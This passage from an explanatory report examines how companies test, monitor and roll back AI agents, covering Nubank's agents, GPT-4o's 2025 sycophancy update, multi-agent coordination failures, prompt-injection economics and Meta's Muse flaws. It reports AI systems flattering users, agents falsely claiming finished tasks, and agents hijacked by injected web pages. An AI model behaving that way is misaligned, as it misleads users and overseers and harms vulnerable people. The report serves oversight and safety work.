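| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

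These gains are large, but the card-delivery agent was compared with a weak baseline that could only look up help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Gupta and colleagues attribute the one drop in self-service to temporary failures of requests to the model.

The table is much weaker evidence about safety. A customer who gets a wrong delivery date, believes it and leaves satisfied raises both the promoter score and the self-service rate. Gupta and colleagues themselves point out that the bank can raise the promoter score without improving the agent, by passing difficult cases to humans and leaving the agent the easy ones.

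The tests before release did predict the live scores. Versions of the card-delivery agent that the judges rated as failing less often also pleased customers more. But the four judges whose accuracy the paper reports agreed with human analysts on only 73% to 89% of cases. The one that checks for failed card replacements was right 82% of the time. At that accuracy it would misjudge about 1,800 of 10,000 conversations, so it could not measure a harm that occurs in one or two of them. Nubank deals with rare errors mainly through the way it designs the system. Its engineers make actions safe to repeat, so that an agent that retries an order doesn't send two cards, and the agents can't make irrevocable decisions about credit.

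### Attackers who wait for a larger audience

More data would solve the problems described so far, but it wouldn't help with harms that occur only when a release is large.

A small release can miss prompt injection attacks because attackers may wait for a larger audience. Suppose a criminal needs $5,000 worth of work to build a web page that tricks a particular agent. One in 1,000 users sends the agent to that page, the trick works on 1% of those visits, and each success yields $200. The criminal can then expect to take a fifth of a cent per user, which comes to $2 from a pilot with 1,000 users and $20,000 from a release to 10 million. The attack becomes profitable only above 2.5 million users. The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same as the release grows, but here growth raises the rate by making the attack profitable.

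Some attackers come early. Security researchers look for flaws in new products to publish them, and a trap written for one company's popular agent may also work on a newcomer's. But the number of incidents in a pilot depends as much on attackers' interest in the agent as on its resistance to attack. A company that wants to measure that resistance has to pay people to attack the agent, as Anthropic did for its browser agent.

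### Agents that meet other agents

If a random 1% of people have an agent, both people have one in only 1 of every 10,000 pairs. At full release both people in every pair have one, so the number of users has grown by a factor of 100 and the number of possible meetings between agents by a factor of 10,000. Friends often adopt a product together, so real pilots contain more of these meetings than random selection would give, but a group of eight people who all have agents will still be very rare at an early stage.

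Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested such groups in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings where users share something limited. Today's models can handle each request alone, but nobody can fully satisfy all of them. In each scenario, the researchers compared a coordinator, one agent acting for everyone, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The researchers normally ran each combination 20 times, with up to five models.

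The table gives the results for two Claude models, with Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second:

| What the users share | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Machines that test code before a release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
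| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
| A group food order, table or trip | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

Most pilot users have an agent that serves only them and has no competition, so such an agent is the more useful baseline for predicting a rollout. Paliskara and colleagues made this comparison for the computing budget, and teams of eight and sixteen agents also scored below that baseline. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action at all fell from 66% to 10%. A successful trial with a few agents would not have predicted this drop.

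The group orders most resemble consumer products. One user might ask for only a side dish, or need to eat early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had been sent this request in at least 94% of completed orders, but the request was in the text its model was working from at the time of payment in only 47% to 67%. When the request had arrived in time, the final order met it in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't. In about two-thirds to three-quarters of all runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing an item that somebody had asked for.

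The failures were often easy to fix once the researchers had seen them. When they reran failed group orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. In the clinic, firmer instructions raised Opus 5's teams to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's score. A coordinator isn't an option when eight friends use agents from four companies. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for real dinners, because the researchers designed the scenarios to make requests compete. Some secondary findings also relied on AI judges that nobody had checked against human judgment.

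Telemetry on individual agents, such as counts of their choices, may not reveal such problems. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of nine agents that had up to eight jobs to complete. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, and in the other, each saw a different number. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall and differed only in how the prompts were distributed among groups. With a model called Sol, agents chose the option labelled A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet no group completed all eight jobs when its members saw the same number, while nine groups did when the numbers differed.

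### Harm that takes months

A five-day release schedule, like the example from Uber, cannot reveal harm that takes longer than five days to appear. An agent might cancel the wrong insurance policy in March, and the user might not find out until a pipe bursts in November. Enrolling a million users instead of a thousand doesn't help, because the release would still end before the harm appeared. A company can learn about such effects by keeping a randomly chosen group off the product for many months and comparing them with people who have it, but the product will have changed by the time the results are available.

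Slow harm is especially hard to catch when the product feels good to use. The best-documented case involves a chatbot rather than an agent, and its live test supported the wrong conclusion.

### The GPT-4o update that won its A/B test

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI regularly retrained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

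OpenAI's engineers produced many candidate versions of ChatGPT, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Results from the offline tests, which use fixed sets of conversations, were generally good too.

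OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, a step it calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too keen to prolong conversations and praise the user, and opened a Slack channel to discuss it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to its quantitative results than to the staff's impressions.

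The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once about absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about a day. The release was gradual, but it took only a day, so the last users got the update before the complaints could arrive.

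The reversal also shows that people notice some harms and miss others. OpenAI restored a version from March, called GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic, but going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. HH was available to everyone for about three days, but sycophantic versions remained the default for much longer. Through the spring and summer, some users spent hours a day in conversations that fed delusions or despair.

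Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. But they exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. At the time, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

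### Why approval can favour the worse version

OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to test it, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the training. Any trick that earned a thumbs-up without improving the answer would raise the score in both. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates makes this worse, because the winner is likely to be the version that relies most on such tricks.

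People also rate an answer when they receive it, before they see its consequences. Someone who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up today and lose their savings next year. The click accurately records how the answer felt, but the later loss never enters the data. OpenAI accepted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A commentator quoted by Fortune suggested that flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side" comparison but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere.

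Counting how many people return each day doesn't fix this, because if a version makes some vulnerable people dependent, their daily returns count as a success. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

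Finally, an average hides what happens to a small minority of users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users per group would include about seven such people in each. Their ratings would barely change the average even if all seven were angry, and they may well be pleased and give high ratings.

An agent can also earn approval for bad behavior. It feels smoother to use if it asks for confirmation less often, and if it wrongly reports that it finished a job, users rate it as highly as one that did, at least until they check. A company that trains or selects its agent on ratings collected at the end of each task will reward both behaviors.

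Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers' vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. Outsiders know about the testers' hunch because it turned out to be right, and they don't know how many false alarms the same testers had raised before. Still, instead of launching or cancelling, OpenAI could have kept the test small for another week and had people or another model grade a sample of the answers for flattery.

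OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports measuring sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. GPT-5's sycophancy was 69% lower than the latest GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users. A live test can detect this kind of harm if the harm is common enough and someone measures it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After the reversal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to improve its A/B tests. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early in an "alpha" phase, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

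OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests within months, as the GPT-5 figures show, and also trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. In October 2025 it released an update it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts, and added more evaluation sets. By 2026 its live experiments included checks on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. In the account OpenAI gave of its process in 2025, no A/B test covered these. But the safety chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) contain no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing it.

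OpenAI's record of announcing changes is mixed. Its *Model Release Notes* now include small changes of tone, such as one in March 2026 that reduced teasing phrases at the end of answers, but the 2026 entries on tone give no known limitations. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time and accidentally shortened another setting at the same time. It did not list either change until 4 February, when it corrected the accidental one. The notes up to August 2026 do not mention an alpha phase.

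Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI is keeping its promise to block launches over bad model behaviour, because a blocked launch leaves no public trace. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The clearest public test of the promise came in August, when OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 to ChatGPT users. Before the release, it ran simulated conversations about self-harm in which an artificial user tries to draw out bad answers. The share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1%, which means the share of unacceptable answers tripled. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but launched the model anyway, because its live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

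This decision was better founded than the one in April 2025. The live experiments measured harmful answers rather than user approval, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on them than the versions OpenAI offered in May. But OpenAI again let a reassuring live test outweigh a warning from another source, although it had promised that such a test would not be enough. It also didn't give a sample size for the live result, so readers can't work out how large an increase in harmful answers the experiments could have missed. OpenAI wrote that it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why its offline and online results disagreed. It had made the same commitment, in the same words, for GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

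## How does a company find out that a released agent is doing harm?

Suppose a user asks an agent to email her tax return to her accountant, Maria. Her contacts include two Marias, and the agent sends the return to the wrong one, a former landlady. The mail server accepts the message, and the agent tells the user the job is done. Nothing has crashed, so monitoring built for ordinary software does not raise an alarm.

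Before anyone stops the release, a person or a program has to notice a misdirected email, an engineer has to trace it to a fault that affects other users too, and someone who can turn the feature off has to hear about it. If the agent carries out a million tasks a day and this fault misdirects an email in one task out of 50,000, 20 emails go astray each day, or 100 over a five-day delay. Qi and colleagues include "alert-to-intervention latency", the time between an alarm and a human stepping in, among the measures a company should track. This measure leaves out the time before the alarm, which may be most of the five days.

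### The record of a run

To find the cause, an engineer needs a record of what the agent did. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this record a trajectory. It contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a mail service) and the results that came back. Many failures can be seen only in the trajectory, because an agent can fail without reporting an error and an early mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later.

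Qi and colleagues list the minimum that such a record should hold. For the misdirected email, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | What an engineer might find |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the task and, in anonymised form, the user | The run that matches the complaint |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and policies | The fault began with Monday's update to the contacts tool |
| The plan, the chosen tools and, if available, the agent's confidence | The agent planned to email "Maria" without checking which one |
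| Tool calls, with inputs, permission checks, outputs and errors | The search returned two people, and the agent took the first |
| Results of safety checks | A classifier passed the attachment |
| Alerts, approvals and human takeovers | The user approved the message |

Recording how long the user looked at the approval prompt would also help, since people approve prompts by reflex. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than the tool calls, and Qi and colleagues want companies to check important claims against logged evidence. They also recommend tracking the share of actions that have a complete record.

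With a good record of the text an agent received, a company can answer questions that a complaint leaves open. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes an employee whose Muse agent sent him bank balances he did not recognise. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to another customer or the model had made them up. If they appear in text the model received, they are a leak. If they appear nowhere in a complete record, the model probably invented them.

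Reading the records takes a lot of work. Huo and colleagues note that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

### Who notices, and when

The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Channel | What it catches well | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of tool calls and permissions | Errors, endless loops, refused permissions | Seconds to hours | Wrong actions that look normal |
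| Automatic classifiers | Known kinds of harm, in every task | Before the action, or minutes after it | New kinds of harm, and mistakes that only the user could recognise |
| Human reviewers reading a sample | Unfamiliar faults, if they are common | Days | Rare harm |
| User complaints | Visible or expensive mistakes | Hours to months | Harm the user never notices, and harm to other people |
| Staff who use the product | Odd behaviour, described in detail | Hours to days | Problems of people who live and work differently |
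| Outside researchers paid for reports | Security flaws | Days to months | Ordinary mistakes |
| The press | Problems that insiders or users want known | Weeks to months | Harm without a source or a striking story |

A company can't always tell from an agent's log that the agent made a mistake. For example, an email to the wrong Maria looks the same in the log as an email to the right one. The user's next action may reveal the error. If she writes "no, the other Maria", or cancels an order a minute after the agent placed it, software can count the correction without waiting for a complaint.

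Classifiers can check every task. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a separate set of models that inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for threats such as prompt injection. They run outside the compartment where the agent works, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to interfere with them. A classifier might flag a tax return that is going to someone who has never received a document from this user, but it can't determine which Maria the user meant.

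People can only complain about harm they notice. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery within a day, but the mental health crises took months to come to light. An agent can also harm people who don't use it, such as a shop that receives false orders, and they have no feedback button in the app. Even when victims complain, the pattern may be hard to spot. If one in five of the people affected by the Maria fault writes to customer support, the company gets four complaints a day. If those are spread over ten support teams, each team sees one every two or three days, and each complaint looks like an isolated mistake.

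Employees can describe a problem precisely and discuss it with colleagues who know the code. Meta has an internal group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse, and many of the more than two dozen posts that Reuters reviewed came from it. But Meta told TechCrunch that employees have access to different versions of Muse from the public (Сизов, 2026, *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*). Some faults that staff report may therefore never reach customers, and a week without staff reports is weaker evidence that the public version works.

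Outside researchers can find flaws without seeing the company's logs. When Muse launched, Meta opened its bug bounty to everyone. The programme pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw, and up to $130,000 if the flaw is a prompt injection that affects one user. One researcher used it to report a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). In October, researchers found more than 6,800 links to shared Muse content in public records of internet addresses, and Meta paused the sharing feature, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026). Such reports show that harm is possible, but the company still has to search its own records to learn whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

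The press sometimes tells the public what the company already knows. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) draws on a Meta source and internal posts to describe flaws that engineers had found before the release. Reporters can also test a claim. Reuters worked with staff at the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to reproduce a fault that a Meta employee had reported. Their tests indicated that the fault was still present ten weeks after launch and could affect other people.

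### Alarms on a changing pattern

A company that waits for incident reports learns of harm only after it has happened. Qi and colleagues recommend also watching for early signs, such as a jump in rule violations, refused permissions or unusual tool use. They suggest "drift detectors", programs that learn how often an agent normally uses each tool and raise an alarm when the mix changes. During a canary release, such an alarm can trigger an automatic rollback. After the canary release, it can prompt the company to rerun its stress tests.

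Suppose the agents send 10,000 emails an hour, and 4% normally go to people the user has never written to. If the emails are independent, the hourly share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The company might set the alarm at 4.6%, three standard deviations above normal. If an update makes the agent guess at addresses and the share rises to 6%, the alarm will almost certainly sound within the first hour.

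The Maria fault would not trigger it, because both Marias are in the user's contacts. Even if all 20 misdirected emails went to strangers, they would raise the daily share by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The more alarms a company sets, the more false alarms it gets. An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal goes off by chance about once in 740 checks. A team that checks 200 measures every hour makes 4,800 checks a day and can expect six or seven false alarms. Raising the thresholds reduces that number, but moderate faults then go undetected for longer. An alarm may also pick up a real but harmless change, such as users buying presents from unfamiliar shops in December.

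A detector that looks for changes in an agent's behavior will miss a fault that was present from the first day, because it learned that fault as part of normal behavior. An absolute limit can still catch the fault. Qi and colleagues suggest close to zero tolerance for breaches of hard rules, such as acting without the required permission.

### Why most flagged tasks are harmless

Suppose one task in 10,000 does serious harm of some kind, so that a million tasks a day include 100 harmful ones. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks, which would be a respectable result in a laboratory test. In one day it produces these numbers:

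| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless tasks | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All tasks | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only one flagged task in 112 is harmful. In general, if p is the share of tasks that do harm, s the share of harmful tasks that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless tasks that it flags by mistake, then

probability that a flagged task is harmful = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

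When harmful tasks are very rare, the share of flagged tasks that are actually harmful depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Catching all 100 harmful tasks instead of 90 would hardly change that share, but if the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, one in 12 flagged tasks would be harmful.

If a reviewer needs three minutes per task, checking every flag takes about 504 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The company can run flagged tasks through a second classifier before people review them. If the second classifier has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, 81 harmful and about 100 harmless tasks remain, which one person could review in about a day. The two classifiers together would miss 19 harmful tasks. In practice, both are likely to misclassify the same unusual tasks, so the gain would be smaller.

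The daily number of flags can also reveal a change in harm, but only a large one, because the number moves up or down by about 100 by chance. If harm doubles, the classifier raises about 90 extra flags, too few to stand out on a single day, whereas a tenfold rise produces about 810 extra.

A company needs to read random samples of tasks to find harm that the classifier was never built to recognise, but this is slow. A team that reads 1,000 random tasks a day will see a harmful one about every ten days. If it reads only unflagged tasks, to learn what the classifier misses, it will find one about every three months.

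The same classifier is more useful before the action than after it. If the agent asks the user to confirm whenever the classifier flags a task, it interrupts only 1% of tasks, and the user can quickly tell whether this is the right Maria. But more than 99% of these prompts would concern harmless tasks, so users might learn to approve them without reading as well.

### From an alert to a decision

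Companies usually then grade the reported incident by severity, and the grade can determine which managers hear about it. Reuters reported that Meta first classified the flaw in users' virtual machines as "SEV-2", its third-highest level. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, heard about the flaws that engineers found before the launch, according to Koebler.

A company can be slower to respond to harm than to detect it. Users complained about GPT-4o at once, but OpenAI took days to begin the rollback. An automatic stop removes this delay for faults that a program can measure. Few programs would detect the Maria fault, so a person has to connect the complaints, and that person needs either the authority to pause email or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

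### The logs contain the user's mail and money

A full record of the misdirected email may include the tax return. If the company keeps full records of a million tasks a day, it stores the private documents of hundreds of thousands of people whose agents did nothing wrong. Qi and colleagues warn that the logs can become a source of leaks, and they advise companies to collect only what is necessary, keep sensitive logs separate and delete them after a fixed time.

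They also acknowledge that removing personal details makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. If software replaces every name in the log with the word "contact", engineers can't tell the two Marias apart, so they can't see the fault. Labels such as "contact 17" and "contact 42" would keep it visible. For harder cases, Qi and colleagues suggest tiered access, where engineers normally see redacted logs and a few people can open fuller ones under strict controls.

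Meta keeps most of a Muse user's data on that user's own virtual machine. Sheasha writes that only limited data leaves the machine, for telemetry and for the language model's computations. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside the machines, but one of its executives acknowledged that it technically could, in an interview quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Fried reports in *Meta's new motto* (2026) that the default settings also allow Meta to train its models on users' interactions with Muse, though users can turn this off.

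### What a sealed machine would hide

Meta plans to offer a "Confidential VM", a version of Muse's virtual machine that Meta cannot open. It would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware. According to Meta's technical paper on a similar system for WhatsApp, unauthorised parties, including Meta, cannot view data while the protected area is processing it. SiliconANGLE reported that users would hold the security keys on their own devices.

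This would protect the tax return from a curious employee or a hacker who breaks into Meta's other systems, but it would also prevent Meta from opening the record when the user complains about the wrong Maria. An operator can still collect some signals from a sealed machine. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists health, capacity and failures, and recommends leaving content logging off by default. An operator can use these signals to detect a machine that has stopped working, but they would not reveal the error in the Maria case, because the machine was working perfectly.

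A company can still learn of harm from outside a sealed system. Users can complain, researchers can attack their own agents, and a mail provider can notice a flood of strange messages. Sealing the system hinders human review most. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a commentary on Meta's sealed chatbot, acknowledges that safety work based on human review becomes harder, but supports the trade-off.

Automatic checks can run inside the sealed machine. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses hardware that forces every run of a model through safety filters and audit logging. Anthropic has raised the possibility of a sealed system that runs a model only with a signature from a safety classifier. Either approach could stop a harmful action without anyone seeing the user's mail.

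The false alarms would be harder to deal with, because no reviewer could open the 9,999 harmless tasks to see why the classifier flagged them. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs.

Sealing the virtual machine would also not be enough if the language model ran elsewhere on ordinary servers, because the agent has to send the model the text it works on. Meta has already built sealed processing for AI features in WhatsApp. Before those features launched, the security firm Trail of Bits found several flaws that undermined the promised privacy, and Meta has fixed them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that such hardware is not "a silver bullet".

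### Summaries that hide the individual

A company can also study groups of tasks without letting its staff read individual ones. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such a system. A language model records the topic and other features of each conversation. Software then groups similar conversations, and the model writes a short description of each group, leaving out private details. The system discards groups that involve too few people, and analysts see only the descriptions and totals.

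In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless by itself, and the pattern was visible only when the conversations were grouped.

Anthropic later applied this kind of analysis to agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company can use this estimate to decide where to concentrate its checks, but it doesn't measure how many of those actions were mistakes.

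Rare harm is hard to detect with these summaries. The 20 users whose agents chose the wrong Maria were sending tax returns, party invitations and medical forms, so a system that groups tasks by topic would put them in different groups. Even if it put them together, the group might be too small to report under the privacy limit.

Another method adds random noise to simple counts. Suppose each of a million users' devices reports whether the user had to correct the agent that day. Half the time, chosen at random, the device reports the truth, and otherwise it reports "yes" or "no" at random, so no single "yes" proves that its sender had to correct the agent. If nobody had a problem, the company would expect 250,000 yeses, with a standard deviation of about 433. If 100 people had one, it would expect only 50 more, too few to distinguish from the noise, but 10,000 people would add about 5,000,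 which would be easy to detect.

Sealed hardware can improve on this by summing the true answers and then adding a little noise to the total. A few units of noise can protect each person while leaving a rise from 20 corrections to 100 visible. An engineer still couldn't learn from the total that the agent had picked the first of two Marias. To discover that, the company would need an affected user to send in the record of her run.

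## What can be undone after a bad release?

Suppose engineers trace the misdirected tax return to Monday's update of the contacts tool. They restore Sunday's version, and from then on the agent asks which Maria the user means, but the former landlady still has the tax return. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on correcting agents mid-task, distinguishes the text an agent is working with from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always cut the text back to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse changes to the world.

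### What a rollback restores

An agent's behaviour depends on its language model, prompt, memory and tools, the logic that coordinates its steps, and the rules on what it may do (Lonkar, 2026, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*). A company that restores only some of these may end up with a combination nobody has tested, such as the old model with a new contacts tool. Lonkar therefore recommends rehearsing the rollback and preparing a recovery package in advance. The package would record the earlier configuration, tool versions, feature flag settings and any steps needed to convert stored data back to the old format.

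Even a complete rollback leaves something behind in each part:

| Part of the agent | What a rollback does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The old model handles new tasks | Tasks still running on the new model |
| Prompt | The earlier standing instructions return | Plans the agent made under the faulty ones |
| Tools | The old contacts search returns | Changes that other companies have made to their own sites |
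| Permissions | The agent loses powers that came with the update | Accounts it opened or access it gave to others |
| Approval rules | The agent asks again before it sends a message | Messages it sent without asking |
| Memory | Nothing, unless the company kept a copy | False or harmful notes |

A fault can recur after a rollback if the agent's memory still contains the mistake. Suppose a faulty release sends a user's tax return to their landlady, Maria, instead of their accountant, also called Maria, and saves the landlady's address under "accountant". Next spring, the restored version will read that note and send the landlady the next return too, without asking which Maria is meant. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), current agents typically add to their long-term memory or overwrite it, with no reliable way to restore an earlier state. The paper proposes version control for memory, similar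 to what programmers use for code.

Restoring all the agents' memories from an earlier backup would also erase what they had correctly learned since, such as a user's new allergy. Deleting only the bad entries is more precise but may not work. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can preserve a deleted item and bring it back later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

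A rollback can also cause new harm. If it returns an agent to its state before it bought the dishwasher filter, the agent has no record of the order and may buy another. *Always-On Agents* also warns that an approval the user has already used may become valid again. One remedy is to keep a log of outside actions that the rollback doesn't touch, and have the agent check it before repeating a step. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a system called ACRFence that works this way.

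### Undoing an action and making up for it

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary apps, sorts actions by how far they can be undone. An action is reversible if another action cancels it completely, as when the agent clears a draft. It is compensatable if its effects persist but another action can offset them, as when a second message corrects a mistaken one. It is irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier state, as when the agent deletes an account's archives.

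The same tool can have some effects that can be remedied and others that can't. A second email fully corrects one that gave the wrong time for dinner, but it can't undo the disclosure once the wrong person has read a tax return. If a company labels "send email" as compensatable, the label will therefore be accurate for most emails but not for the most harmful ones. Payments also vary, since a shop may refund a card payment but money transferred to a scammer usually can't be recovered.

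Since the 1980s, database engineers have used a method called a saga to deal with actions they cannot simply reverse. They divide a long job into steps and pair each step with a compensating one. Suppose an agent books a flight, reserves a hotel and then finds that the user's conference has moved to another week. The software runs the compensating steps in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this method to agents. Under its rules, engineers classify each action in advance as fully compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and the agent needs explicit authorisation for the last kind.

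A compensating step, such as cancelling a plane ticket the agent bought, can fail or cost money, because the airline may refuse the cancellation or charge a fee. Other people may also have acted on the original booking. If a friend's agent has already booked a seat on the same flight, cancelling the first ticket leaves the friend travelling alone.

Disclosure is the hardest action to undo. The company can ask the landlady to delete the tax return, but it can't check whether she has deleted it or made a copy. *Can You Undo It?* therefore doesn't classify a disclosure as undone just because a file has been restored.

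### Four ways to respond

A company that discovers a fault can do more than roll back:

| Response | In the Maria case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Restore the old contacts tool | Engineers have to know which version was sound |
| Switch off one function | Let the agent draft emails but not send them | Works only if the company built the switch beforehand |
| Suspend the whole service | Stop every agent | Interrupts harmless tasks, some of them halfway through |
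| Compensate | Warn the affected users and pay for their losses | Requires finding those users, and cannot retrieve the document |

The first three limit further harm, and only compensation deals with harm already done. In the Maria case, a sensible company would turn off sending at once, because it can do that without knowing the cause. It would then restore the old contacts tool, search its records for other emails sent the same way, and contact the people affected.

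Suspending everything is the surest way to stop an unknown fault, but it can also do damage. An agent might have paid for a flight and not yet booked the hotel, or be waiting to cancel a subscription before it renews at midnight. For routine updates, Ge and colleagues describe letting running tasks finish on the version they started with, but doing so in an emergency rollback would be a mistake because that version is the faulty one.

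### How much harm happens before the stop

The expected number of harmful tasks before a company stops a release is

users exposed × tasks per user per hour × share of tasks that do harm × hours to detect and halt

Suppose an agent has 10 million users who each give it one task an hour, and a faulty update makes one task in 10,000 harmful. That is 1,000 harmful tasks an hour, or 12,000 if the company needs 12 hours to detect the fault and halt the release. Had the company released the update to only 5% of users, the total would be 600. To keep the total that low with a full release, the company would have to halt it within 36 minutes, and few companies could find an unfamiliar fault and act on it that fast.

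The comparison assumes that detection takes equally long in both cases, but it may take longer in the smaller group. Suppose the company notices the fault after 20 complaints, and one affected user in five complains immediately. It then notices after about 100 harmful tasks, whatever the size of the release. That takes six minutes with 10 million users and two hours with 500,000. The smaller stage prevents harm mainly after the company has noticed the fault, while engineers look for the cause and someone decides what to do. If this takes ten hours, another 10,000 harmful tasks occur at full release, compared with 500 at the 5% stage.

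A slow rollback adds to the harm. OpenAI took about a day to return users to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025. If a company moved 10 million agent users back at a steady pace over 24 hours, half of them on average would still have the faulty version, resulting in another 12,000 harmful tasks.

The formula counts tasks without weighting them by severity, so a duplicate filter and a leaked medical record each count as one. A company therefore needs to run the calculation separately for the kinds of harm it cannot compensate for.

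### A release procedure with four states

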